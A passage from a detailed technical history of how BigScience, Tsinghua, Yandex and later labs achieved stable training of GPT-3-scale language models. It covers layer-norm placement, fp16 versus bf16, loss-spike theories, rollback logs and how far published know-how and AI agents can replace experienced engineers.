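BLOOM trained stably at OpenAI's learning rate, while OPT-175B used twice that rate, which fits the suspicion that Meta had set it too high. But the two models also differed in data, architecture and number format, which could also explain BLOOM's stability. BLOOM's number format, bf16, does not guarantee a smooth run by itself, since PaLM used it too and still had loss spikes.

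### The price of the extra normalization layer

During the trial runs, the engineers found that training became much more stable if they used a layer norm to rescale the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) before the first layer. They got the idea from a recommendation in bitsandbytes, an open-source library.

Le Scao and colleagues measured how this affects quality by training two models with 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They tested both on 27 tasks without worked examples, where random guessing would score 33.3%.

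| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without the extra layer norm, 112 billion tokens | 42.79% |
| Without the extra layer norm, 300 billion tokens | 43.46% |
| With the extra layer norm, 300 billion tokens | 42.24% |

The extra layer norm lowered performance by 1.2 points, more than the model had gained from training on 188 billion additional tokens. BigScience kept it in BLOOM anyway, because a slightly weaker model was better than one that diverged halfway through its allotted supercomputer time.

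The trial model that needed the layer norm was trained in fp16, and *BLOOM* acknowledges that bf16 might have made the layer norm unnecessary. Nobody trained a second BLOOM without it, so the loss in quality it caused at 176 billion parameters is also unknown. A team that knew exactly why the trial runs had failed could have left it out with more confidence.

On a set of English language tests, BLOOM generally scored below OPT-175B without worked examples but matched or beat it with one. This is weak evidence about the effect of the layer norm, because only 30% of BLOOM's training text was English. In a separate test with small models, training on 13 languages instead of English alone lowered the English score by 3.2 points.

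### Help from the people who wrote the code

Hugging Face names six people from outside the company as the project's engineering foundation. Five of them had worked on the open libraries: Ruwase, Jeff Rasley and Samyam Rajbhandari on DeepSpeed, and Deepak Narayanan and Jared Casper on Megatron-LM. All five also co-authored the BLOOM paper.

| Group | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's DeepSpeed team | many weeks of work on the project's needs, including the bf16 optimizer, and advice before and during training |
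| Nvidia's Megatron-LM team | answers to numerous questions and practical advice |
| PyTorch team | bug fixes while BigScience prepared the run |
| GENCI and IDRIS | the chips, system administration and replacement of faulty GPUs |
| Hugging Face | more than half a dozen full-time employees, who worked out how to train the model and ran the training |

BigScience is therefore a poor example of what a lab could do with the public repositories alone. One of the published code's developers filled a gap in it, and the advice against fp16 came from people who had just trained a larger model. A lab without these contacts could have found the formula for the starting values in the paper by Smith and colleagues, but would have had to write its own optimizer or use Megatron-LM's without ZeRO.

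The developers' help continued into the last days of training. BigScience had to move from 48 servers to 24 on 4 July, but a checkpoint saved for one layout would not load in another. The tool that converted the checkpoint relied on another of Ruwase's unmerged branches. It combined the pieces of the checkpoint into separate files, one for each of the model's weights and optimizer values, so that the software could divide them again for the new layout. The conversion took about 50 minutes.

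Even with this help, preparation took a lot of computing. *BLOOM* attributes only 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final run, and the rest to trial runs, evaluation and other work. Meta had estimated that the final run accounted for about half of OPT-175B's emissions. Emissions are only a rough guide to computing time, but they suggest that BigScience's smooth final run depended partly on the computing done beforehand.

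The project published much of what it learned. BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*, the front page of its repository, links to the training scripts, the logs, and day-by-day chronicles of both the failed model and BLOOM, including a separate chronicle of the weeks before the main run. Other labs could read about the freezes on 48 servers and the remedies that had not worked, without needing contacts at Microsoft or Nvidia.

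## GLM-130B: stable training worked out again at Tsinghua

Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up Zhipu AI trained GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, between 6 May and 3 July 2022. Meta had just published the OPT-175B logbook, so GLM-130B looks like a good test of how much one lab's record can spare the next. The dates make it a poor one. The logbook came out in the first days of May, when the Tsinghua team already had four months of failed trials behind it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, write that Meta and BigScience met similar difficulties "concurrently". (Aohan Zeng, the first author, is not the Zeng of the PanGu-α paper.)

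In December 2021 the GLM-130B team surveyed how other labs had trained models of this size, including GPT-3 and Gopher, and found little public information about their methods or problems. BigScience's chronicle of its 104-billion-parameter model, whose training diverged, was already online, but the team didn't mention it in the project's timeline.

GLM-130B is smaller than GPT-3 but trained on more text, about 400 billion tokens, so the compute is almost the same:

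6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Seven months from first meeting to finished model

The project began at a brainstorming meeting in December 2021, according to *GLM-130B*, an account by Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG). The group had already built a sparse model with 1.75 trillion parameters and now wanted a dense one that anyone could download. It had no sponsor when it started in January on a small loan of GPUs, and from March it tested its code on borrowed clusters with four kinds of chips. On 26 April Zhipu AI offered 96 servers with eight A100s each, and the final run started ten days later.

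| 2022 | Hardware and software faults | Unstable training |
|---|---|---|
| January | random hardware failures, unexpectedly high memory use | the model would not converge |
| February | training far slower than calculated, bugs in the pipeline code | none listed |
| March | faulty restarts from checkpoints, failure to launch on more than 2,000 nodes | batches of up to 12,000 sequences, which hurt learning |
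| April | text paired with the wrong labels, abnormal memory use | very large embedding gradients, divergence after several thousand steps |
| May and June | hardware failures, a mistake in part of the training data | more divergence at first, then a few late spikes |

Zeng and colleagues rarely record how long a problem lasted, so the time spent on each kind can only be estimated roughly. Hardware and software problems took up most of February and March, and stability problems took up much of April and the start of May. These problems may not have delayed the final run much, because the team had no cluster to run it on until Zhipu AI helped it get one.

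In April, a trial diverged after a week, and the team eventually traced the failure to its data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips. Different pipeline stages had started from different random seeds, so the first stage read one piece of text while the last stage checked the predictions against another. This bug looks like training instability on a loss curve, but changing the learning rate would not have fixed it.

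### What the team borrowed and what it repaired

The software came from Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. DeepSpeed supplied the first stage of ZeRO and the pipeline schedule that alternates forward and backward passes. Tsinghua KEG lists debugging the combined parallelism in these "new" frameworks among the causes of delay. DeepSpeed's memory-saving code also had certain function names hard-coded, so the team's own layers used far too much memory until someone found the cause.

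The team also fixed problems in its own code and machines. The data loader did not save its random state, which caused problems when training restarted. Engineers merged small operations to speed up training and changed Linux network settings so that a job could start on 6,000 nodes. A second Tsinghua group, which specializes in parallel computing, helped fix most of the bugs. BigScience also had experts to call on, at Microsoft and Nvidia.

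Choosing the hyperparameters took less work. The width of 12,288 comes from GPT-3, and the values for Adam's β2, weight decay and gradient clipping match GPT-3's. The standard deviation of the initial parameters is 0.0052, which is what the formula from Smith and colleagues gives for this width. The peak learning rate is a third higher than GPT-3's, and the batch, at 8.7 million tokens, is 2.7 times as large.

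The team chose the number of parameters so that the finished model would run on one server. At two bytes each, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which fits in the 320 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s.

### Where to put the layer norm

The first of the two main stability measures concerns the position of the layer norm (LN), which rescales a vector to a standard size. In the formulas below, f is either attention or the feedforward network, and x is the running total to which both add their output.

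| Arrangement | Formula | Result in the Tsinghua trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, used in GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM | x + f(LN(x)) | diverged |
| Post-LN, from the original transformer | LN(x + f(x)) | diverged |
| Sandwich-LN | x + LN(f(LN(x))) | diverged |
| DeepNorm | LN(αx + f(x)), with α = √(2 × layers) | stable, with one further change |

Pre-LN never rescales the running total itself, and Zeng and colleagues found that its values could become extremely large in the deeper layers. Post-LN keeps the total bounded but is hard to train in a deep network. A rough calculation suggests why. If f(x) is always as large as x and unrelated to it, adding the two and rescaling leaves the old signal at 1/√2 of its strength. GLM-130B has 70 layers and so 140 additions, which would reduce the original signal to 2⁻⁷⁰ of its strength.

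DeepNorm multiplies the running total by α before adding. For 70 layers, α is √140, or about 11.8. Each addition then preserves

11.8 / √(11.8² + 1) ≈ 99.6%

of the old signal, and 140 of them preserve about 61%. DeepNorm also divides the starting values of the feedforward network and of two of attention's matrices by the same 11.8, which makes f(x) smaller and preserves even more. The network therefore begins by passing its input through almost unchanged, and an update to one layer disturbs the later ones less.

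Finding a stable way to train GLM-130B took more than 30 failed trials at around 100 billion parameters. The team then compared Sandwich-LN with DeepNorm, which kept the gradient small and did not spike early in training. DeepNorm was published in March 2022 and was only about two months old, so a lab that started a year earlier could not have copied it.

The main text of the GLM-130B paper gives DeepNorm most of the credit for stable training. But according to the timeline in the appendix, training "still disconverges" after the switch to DeepNorm, and succeeds only after a change to how attention handles numbers. The evidence supports crediting the two changes together more than DeepNorm alone.

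### Keeping fp16

That further change dealt with attention scores too large for fp16, a problem BigScience had also suspected. The Tsinghua team first tried a trick from CogView, an earlier image-generating model by some of the same people. The trick subtracts the largest score from every score, which doesn't change the resulting attention weights, but GLM-130B still diverged.

The team then moved the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, to fp32. Lecture slides by Tsinghua KEG (2023) give the calculation, written here with c for an extra scaling factor:

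weights = FP16( softmax( FP32( QKᵀ / (c√d) ) × c ) )

Q and K are the queries and keys, and d is their length. If c is 10, the chip first stores a score of 100,000 in fp16 as 10,000. The software then converts it to fp32, multiplies it by 10 and applies the softmax. The weights this produces lie between 0 and 1, so they fit into fp16 again. This made the CogView trick unnecessary, and dropping it made training faster.

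BLOOM's engineers had avoided such overflows by switching to bf16, and the A100s at Tsinghua supported that format too. Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for staying with fp16. In their tests bf16 used about 15% more memory, because the software added up gradients in fp32. More importantly to them, V100s and some other chips cannot run bf16, and they wanted as many people as possible to be able to use the model. (Converting a bf16 model to fp16 afterwards is risky, since its internal values may have grown beyond fp16's range.)

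Fp16 was a reasonable choice for a model meant to run on old hardware, but according to the paper, it caused frequent spikes that took months to investigate. A lab that had A100s and only wanted a finished model would probably have done better to follow BigScience.

### Shrinking the embedding gradient

The second main measure came from Zeng and colleagues' observation that the length of the gradient usually jumped a few steps before training collapsed. The jump usually came from the embedding layer, the table of vectors for individual tokens. Early in training, this layer's gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and it fluctuated wildly. Researchers working on image models had solved a similar problem by freezing the first layer, but a language model has to learn its embeddings.

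The team instead used a line of code that had first appeared in CogView:

embedding = α × embedding + (1 − α) × detach(embedding)

(This α is unrelated to the α in DeepNorm.) The function "detach" returns the same numbers but makes the software treat them as constants when computing the gradient. The two terms add up to the original embedding, so the model's predictions stay the same. Only the first term contributes to the gradient, which shrinks to α times its normal size. In the team's experiments, α = 0.1 removed most of the spikes and took almost no extra time.

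Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its own recent size, which mostly cancels a constant factor, so it isn't obvious why shrinking the embedding gradient tenfold should work. Gradient clipping may be part of the reason. In April the team measured embedding gradients with a length above 170. With a limit of 1, clipping would divide every layer's gradient by at least 170, and by a different number whenever the embedding gradient jumped. A smaller embedding gradient affects the other layers less and is less likely to overflow in fp16.

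In April the team had also tried BigScience's remedy, an extra layer norm after the embeddings, and found it "almost equivalent" to gradient shrinking. The team chose gradient shrinking and justified this in the paper by citing BigScience's finding that the extra layer norm lowers quality. Here, at least, one project's published experiment supported another's decision, although the team may have learned of the result only after choosing.

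### The final run

The 768 chips ran at 32.5% utilization, not counting repeated forward passes, which is close to the figures for OPT-175B and BLOOM. At that speed, training on 400 billion tokens would take 46 days, but the run took 58. The team therefore lost about 12 days, or 20% of the run, compared with 14% for BLOOM and 41% to 46% for OPT-175B. The team appears to have hoped to train on more text, judging by the warmup periods for the learning rate and batch size, which are exactly 0.5% and 2.5% of 450 billion tokens.

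Hardware failures probably caused most of the loss. Zeng and colleagues report many of them but only three divergences, all late in the run, and say that further shrinking the embedding gradient helped each time. In the timeline's slightly different account, the team reduced α from 1 to 0.1 when the late spikes appeared, so it is unclear whether gradient shrinking was on from the beginning.

The paper draws too sharp a contrast when it presents this as an advance on OPT-175B, whose method it calls "manual adjusting", and on BLOOM, which gave up some quality for stability. According to the timeline, the Tsinghua team also lowered the learning rate and skipped batches of text when spikes appeared, and found both "sometimes useful". BLOOM trained in bf16 and spiked once, but the paper groups it with the models that spiked often because of fp16. That description fits BigScience's failed trial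 model.

### Did it match GPT-3?

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), no worked examples | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), five examples | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench-lite (24 varied tasks), no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Winograd273 (what a pronoun refers to), no examples | 84.3% | 88.3% |
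| Natural Questions (factual questions from memory) | 11.7% | 14.6% |

In the team's own comparisons, which use some GPT-3 scores from other publications, GLM-130B scored about the same as GPT-3 or slightly higher. But the two models differ in ways that make the scores hard to interpret.

GLM-130B learned by filling in blanks, which were short spans in some texts and the whole ending in others. In the remaining text, it could relate each token to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which GPT-3 cannot do. When Zeng and colleagues restricted their model to earlier tokens, its LAMBADA score was comparable to GPT-3's, and it did worse than GPT-3 on two of three tests of writing summaries and descriptions.

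Another 5% of the training tokens came from 74 datasets of tasks with instructions. This probably helped on tests without worked examples. Adding three examples raised GLM-130B's BIG-bench-lite score by only 1.8 points, compared with 8.8 for GPT-3, and the paper gives the instruction data as one reason for the small gain. For about the first half of the run, the team also trained by mistake on datasets that the collection's creators had set aside for testing. The team excluded the affected datasets from its main comparisons, which left fewer standard tests to use.

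### YaLM-100B

The Russian company Yandex released YaLM-100B on 23 June 2022, while GLM-130B was still training. Yandex's *YaLM 100B* reports that the 100-billion-parameter model trained for 65 days on 800 A100s, using DeepSpeed and ideas from a Megatron-LM example. Training must have begun by about 19 April, so Yandex did not have Meta's logbook when it started either.

YaLM-100B was also prone to divergence, according to the summary of its developers' advice in Analytics India Magazine's *Everyone is Open Sourcing their Language Models*. The developers stored the parameters in bf16, used a more precise format for the most sensitive calculations and added a layer norm after the embeddings. They also trained on easier material first. Apart from training on easier material first, their solution looks much more like BLOOM's than GLM-130B's.

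The magazine gives 300 billion training tokens, which works out to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 57% of GPT-3's compute. Each chip averaged about 40 teraFLOP/s over the 65 days, including any stops. The same calculation for GLM-130B gives 81 teraFLOP/s.

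## How the know-how for stable training was later written down

By the summer of 2022, engineers at Google, Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua had found quite a few remedies for unstable training. They could rarely say why a remedy worked, so nobody could be sure it would help a model with a different shape or optimizer.

Much of this knowledge did not stay with the people who ran those models, as it would have if it were tacit in Collins's sense. From 2023 on, researchers published explanations for several of the remedies, which others can read and test. OpenAI probably could not have published these explanations in 2020, because there is no sign that anyone had them yet.

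### Meta's theory of the loss spike

Several of the OPT engineers helped to train four more models, with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, and recorded what Adam was doing when the loss spiked. Molybog and colleagues report that the two smallest models never diverged, the third had moderate trouble and the largest spiked again and again. They trace the spikes to a small constant, ε, in Adam's formula:

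step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m and v are Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square. The constant prevents division by zero. Meta set it to 10⁻⁸, the value in the GPT-3 paper.

Gradients are normally so much larger than ε that ε makes no difference. In the 546-billion-parameter model, however, four layers each had a whole gradient with a norm below 10⁻⁸. If a parameter's gradient holds steady at 10⁻¹⁰, its step is only 1% of the learning rate, so the layer practically stops changing. Because the batches are also very large, the layer's gradient is then nearly the same at every step.

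The rest of the model keeps learning, and eventually a batch requires the frozen layer to change too, so that layer's gradient jumps. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ gives a step of 91% of the learning rate, so thousands of previously frozen parameters all start to move at nearly the full learning rate. They also move in a poor direction, because when gradients repeat, Adam's division cancels their sizes and leaves little more than their signs. The loss rises, which makes the next gradient larger still. This cycle usually ends when the gradients are no longer consistent from one step to the next.

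This would explain why PaLM's loss spiked on certain batches but not when Google's engineers trained on the same text from a different checkpoint, which had puzzled them. A batch causes a spike only if the optimizer is already in the unstable state, so skipping that batch prevents the spike.

Molybog and colleagues' theory does not explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down. They also blame Adam mainly because all the large runs they knew of had used it or a close variant, and they note that confirming Adam's role would require training a similar model with a different optimizer.

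### Attention scores that grow without limit

Researchers understand another failure better. BigScience and the Tsinghua team had worried about attention scores too large for fp16, but scores can do harm long before they overflow. For a query q and a key k, each a list of d numbers, the score is:

score = (q · k) / √d

If two tokens score 1 and 2, the softmax gives them weights of 27% and 73%. If the queries and keys both double in size, the scores quadruple to 4 and 8, and the weights become 2% and 98%. If the queries and keys double again, the scores become 16 and 32, and the first token's weight falls to about one ten-millionth.

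The head now copies from a single token and ignores the rest. It also has trouble learning anything else, because the gradient that passes back through the softmax is proportional to

weight × (1 − weight),

which has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.0000001.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that attention scores grow because queries and keys get longer, not because they point in more similar directions. The growth also occurred in a version of attention without a softmax, so the softmax is not the cause.

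The cure is to apply a layer norm to each query and key before comparing them. This rescales the entries so that their average square is 1, which gives every list a length of √d. The product of two such lists is at most d, so the score is at most

d / √d = √d,

or about 11.3 for heads as wide as GPT-3's. The parameters that produce the queries and keys can grow as much as they like without raising this limit. (Many versions let the model learn a multiplier for the normalized entries, which can move it.) In BigScience's failed trial model, with heads 512 wide, even the sum before division could not have exceeded 512, far below fp16's maximum. That might not have saved the run, since BigScience's own fix for overflow at this point had not been enough.

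Mostafa Dehghani and others described the method in 2023, for an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues note that it drew on research by Justin Gilmer and others that was still unpublished. The method takes a few lines of code, so it would have been easy to write down for a lab that lacked it in 2021.

### Large-model failures in small models

Meta's engineers had struggled to reproduce OPT-175B's hardest problems in smaller models. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two kinds of large-model failure in small models by raising the learning rate. They trained models of many sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without normalized queries and keys, the learning rate at which training broke down fell as the models grew, so a small model at a high rate failed in the same way as a large one at a moderate rate. With normalization, a model with 1.2 billion parameters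 trained successfully at 0.3, 1,500 times the peak rate OpenAI had used for a model of about that size.

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict a failure. Every run in which an attention score passed 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the highest scores of the smaller models, which implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a highest score close to the predicted one. In a separate test, they fixed the size of a tiny model's attention scores. Its loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than the loss of a model that looks only at the latest token.

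BigScience had needed 128 GPUs just to hold one copy of its trial model. Once small models could show the same fault, a university group could study it. But raising the learning rate in a small model may not reproduce every effect of size. Molybog and colleagues had argued that a spike reproduced in a small model might not have the same cause or fix, which is why they used such large ones. The two papers are compatible because Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes.

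Their results support part of Meta's theory. Gradients shrank towards ε as models grew, and lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the model with 4.8 billion parameters at a high learning rate. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. Teams that copied OpenAI's ε were therefore using a value that can be too large for bigger models.

Wortsman and colleagues also summarize research that explains why a low β2 helps. During training, the loss tends to become more sharply curved until Adam's steps are too long. A low β2 lets Adam shorten its steps in time, but with a high β2, its running average of squared gradients lags behind and the loss spikes. According to *COPUS*, the same lag can cause a spike when engineers increase the batch size and learning rate together, because for a few steps Adam still relies on gradients from before the change.

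### A fault that appears late

In the other failure that Wortsman and colleagues reproduced, the model's output scores drift far from zero. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Google had noticed the drift with PaLM and had added a small penalty to the loss, called z-loss, to limit it. It was unclear why the drift did harm, since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and adding 1,000 to all of them should not change the probabilities.

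*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* traces the harm to rounding. If two tokens have scores of 0 and 1, their probabilities are 27% and 73%. If both scores then drift up by 1,000, they should become 1,000 and 1,001. But neighbouring bf16 values in that range are 4 apart, so the chip stores both scores as 1,000, and each token gets 50%.

In tests with 28 million parameters, training failed earliest when the output layer used only bf16, later when it mixed formats, and not at all in fp32. Such runs look normal for a long time before the loss rises permanently. The drift worsens as training continues. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the paper's main experiments used about 240, so labs have more reason to worry about this failure now than in 2020. The largest model in these experiments had 1.4 billion parameters, and the learning rates were deliberately high.

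Labs used Google's penalty without waiting for the explanation. The open project Marin, for example, kept it in its 2026 recipe after tests in which removing it made results substantially worse.

### What newer training accounts disclose

In November 2026, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for *K2-Horizon*, its family of six models, along with the logs of 58 training runs. All six models still use several of the GPT-3 paper's settings, with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95 for Adam's two averages and the gradient clipped at 1.0.

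The team set the learning rate using a rule fitted to its own small experiments, in which the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters. Extending this rule from the rates the team used gives a peak between 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ is in that range, while Meta's rate for OPT-175B was about twice OpenAI's. The match may be partly luck, since K2-Horizon's batches are much larger, but it adds to the suspicion that Meta's rate was too high.

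The logs also show how unstable training can still be. The table gives the number of rollbacks, which are restarts that went back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

| Model | Steps | Rollbacks | Per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
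| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion, sparse | 1,100,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, sparse, first phase | 210,000 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, sparse, second phase | 240,000 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The largest model's deepest rollback discarded about 141 billion tokens of training, almost half of what GPT-3 was trained on but less than 1% of this model's run. Size does not fully explain the pattern of rollbacks. The 7-billion-parameter model needed more than three times as many as the 32-billion-parameter model, although both were trained on the same text in the same order.

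Spikes also continued late into training. The team suspects this was because the learning rate stayed at its peak throughout pretraining for every model except the smallest. The smallest model's learning rate declined, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run.

For the largest model, the team wrote a program that automates part of the engineers' judgement. Every 30 minutes, it reads the latest loss values. If the loss is above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 for at least one of them, the program restarts training from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. The thresholds suit only this run, and someone has to reset them if the normal level of the loss changes.

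The program did not always work. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there, and only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point. Soon afterwards the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, until a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The team had deliberately let the program repeat itself so that an engineer would notice the repeated failures, step in and decide how far to go back. The rollback was about 3,500 steps in the first case and 500 in the second. Choosing that distance is close to the kind of judgement that Collins would call tacit.

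Spikes are also still hard to predict early. The Tsinghua team had noticed that the gradient usually jumped shortly before training collapsed. K2-Horizon's logs show the same pattern, but only in the last ten steps before a spike. The gradient's behavior 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable value as a warning.

Other recent runs went more smoothly, though the labs had access to much the same literature. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one loss spike during the training of a sparse model that uses 11 billion parameters per token. The model's developers credit fixes guided by a system that continuously logged the state of the optimizer and the expert networks. K2-Horizon's detector counts even one-step blips, so the two spike counts are not comparable, but its 40 rollbacks strongly suggest that the run was not smooth.

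### Faults that each team still finds for itself

Theories of instability don't help engineers fix a slow disk or a bug in a data loader. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published reports because they "only show what worked" and leave out the late-night debugging. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model was trained on 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025).

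A reader's summary, *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), lists several of the faults. The team moved its training text to fast drives inside the servers so that it could be read quickly enough, but training kept slowing down. The data loader was building an index that grew with the number of steps, so the team replaced it with an older, proven loader. The team also set aside a spare server, which cut the downtime for a failed machine from an hour and a half to nothing. Meta's engineers had learned the value of spare servers in 2021.

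The fault that wasted the most training appeared after a trillion tokens, when the model was doing worse than expected. The software split each layer among several chips and gave them all the same random seed, when each needed its own. As a result, every chip presumably drew the same starting values for its part of a matrix. The team had to start again and lost about an eleventh of the planned training. The training of GLM-130B had run into the opposite mistake, with different seeds where the chips needed the same one. An engineer who had read about that bug would have known that seeds can cause trouble, but not that these chips needed different ones.

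This kind of knowledge is easy to write down afterwards, but it is of limited use to the next team, whose machines and software will fail in other ways. The more general skill was noticing when a model was slightly worse than it should have been, even though its loss curve looked normal. Larger teams now plan for faults they cannot foresee. K2-Horizon's developers treat automatic restarts after hardware failures as routine, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) studies storage bottlenecks, patterns in automatic retries and signs that precede failures in a training run on 504 GPUs.

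### Can AI agents replace experienced engineers?

A lab without experienced people might now turn to AI agents. The most relevant test is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41.

That is a large part of what a follower lacked in 2021. GLM-130B's data-loader bug, for instance, was this kind of problem. But OpenAI built the test from problems its researchers had already recognized and solved. During a live run, someone first has to suspect a bug, and a loss spike may occur without one.

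Agents can also tune training at small scale. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent gets one H100 GPU and has to make a small language model reach a target score as quickly as possible. Astra did better than OpenAI's previous model. *AlphaLab* (2026) gave agents a similar task, with at most 20 minutes of training and fewer than 100 million parameters. Their designs included normalized queries and keys, so agents can apply at least some of the know-how that researchers have written down. Each campaign took about 40 hours and cost $150 to $200 in AI model fees, plus the price of the chips.

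Agents can also help choose how to split a model across chips. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, describes OptiCo, a system in which several agents choose these settings for Megatron-LM. This choice is much easier to automate than one whose result shows up days later, because speed is easy to measure within minutes.

The evidence is thinner for faults across many machines. According to the survey, researchers now test agents on diagnosing real failures in AI clusters, but not on repairing them. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems and found "substantial gaps", partly because the agents settled on one explanation too early. Those systems are general software, so the result applies only loosely to training runs. OpenAI also cautions that its own small-scale training test "does not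 demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate" the largest runs.

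## Comparing the cases: how much time the published material saved

The table lists the eleven models roughly in the order they finished training. Months are counted from May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper appeared.

| Model (lab) | Months to finish training | Months to announcement | Parameters (billions) | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Software | Earlier experience | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
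| Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 | 19 | 280 | 1.6 | own, on JAX | scaling work since late 2019, a senior hire from OpenAI | no fp32 master copy |
| PanGu-α (Huawei and partners) | at most 11 | 11 | 207 | about 0.16 | own, MindSpore | maker of the chips and framework | under-trained |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | at most 12 | 12 | 204 | 0.2 to 2.2 | Megatron-LM | not documented | none published |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | about 13 | 15 | 178 | 1.0 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | a model like GPT-2 | overflows, dead attention heads, broken hardware |
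| Megatron-Turing NLG (Nvidia, Microsoft) | about 14 | 17 | 530 | 2.7 | their own open libraries | models of 8 and 17 billion | runs that did not converge |
| PaLM (Google) | about 18 | 23 | 540 | 8 | own, Pathways | a 137-billion model | about 20 loss spikes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 | 21 | 20 | 0.18 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | models up to 6 billion | a misplaced layer norm |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 20 | 24 | 175 | 1.0 | Megatron-LM, own FSDP | dense models up to 13 billion | ten false starts, dozens of restarts |
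| YaLM-100B (Yandex) | at most 25 | 25 | 100 | 0.57 | DeepSpeed, parts of Megatron-LM | not documented | divergences |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 26 | 26 | 176 | 1.2 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | a 13-billion model | a failed 104-billion trial |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua, Zhipu AI) | 26 | 27 | 130 | 1.0 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | a large sparse model | over 30 failed trials |

Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of these models for Rethink Priorities, estimated the finishing dates marked "about". The figure for OPT-175B is 24 months when counted by calendar month, but only 23 full months had passed.

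DeepMind matched GPT-3 in seven months without the open code. Naver took about twelve months with it, and Meta, the only lab to finish a deliberate copy, took 23 months to publish one. The two fastest projects wrote their own software, while the five slowest all used Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed or both. It is more likely that labs able to write their own software could also start early than that open code slows a lab down.

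### Why the delays do not measure the code's effect

A delay counted from May 2020 includes the time before a team started work. Meta's engineers made their first attempts at OPT-175B around October 2021 and finished in early January 2022, so about 17 of the 20 months passed before they began. Better software could have shortened those 17 months only if Meta was waiting for software, and nothing suggests that it was. The Tsinghua team finished last but needed only seven months from its first meeting.

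The labs also differed in how much they wanted such a model. Google had the means in 2020 but took about 18 months. According to Cottier, this was because OpenAI focused most on scaling language models, DeepMind somewhat less and Google least. Some groups were also limited by a lack of chips. Tsinghua got its cluster only ten days before the final run, and EleutherAI never got one large enough for a model of GPT-3's size.

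Failed projects mostly go unreported, since a company that gave up after six months would have had little reason to announce it. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, Meta's and EleutherAI's. Successful projects can also stay secret, as Gopher did for a year. In his survey, which ran to September 2022, Cottier also found two large Chinese models that are not in the table, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 (245 billion parameters) and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan (260 billion).

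### Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 people. About 17 of them had worked on large language models, and the rest on AI governance. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, learned to predict text and used at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. He says many of his numbers could be off by a large factor, and many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

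He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest accelerant, followed by donated computing power and then by open-source training tools. The biggest obstacle was access to compute, and the next was finding people with the right expertise. He estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. (Salaries understate the difficulty of hiring, because they leave out the search for people who can do the work.)

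The ranking of accelerants compares publicity, which persuades labs to start a replication, with tools, which help labs that have already decided to. So publicity could rank first overall even if Megatron-LM saved a particular lab more months. When Cottier ranks only the published materials that helped other labs, he rates software tools most important, at 5 out of 5. He gives 4 to methods gathered from many papers, and 3 each to open datasets and smaller open models.

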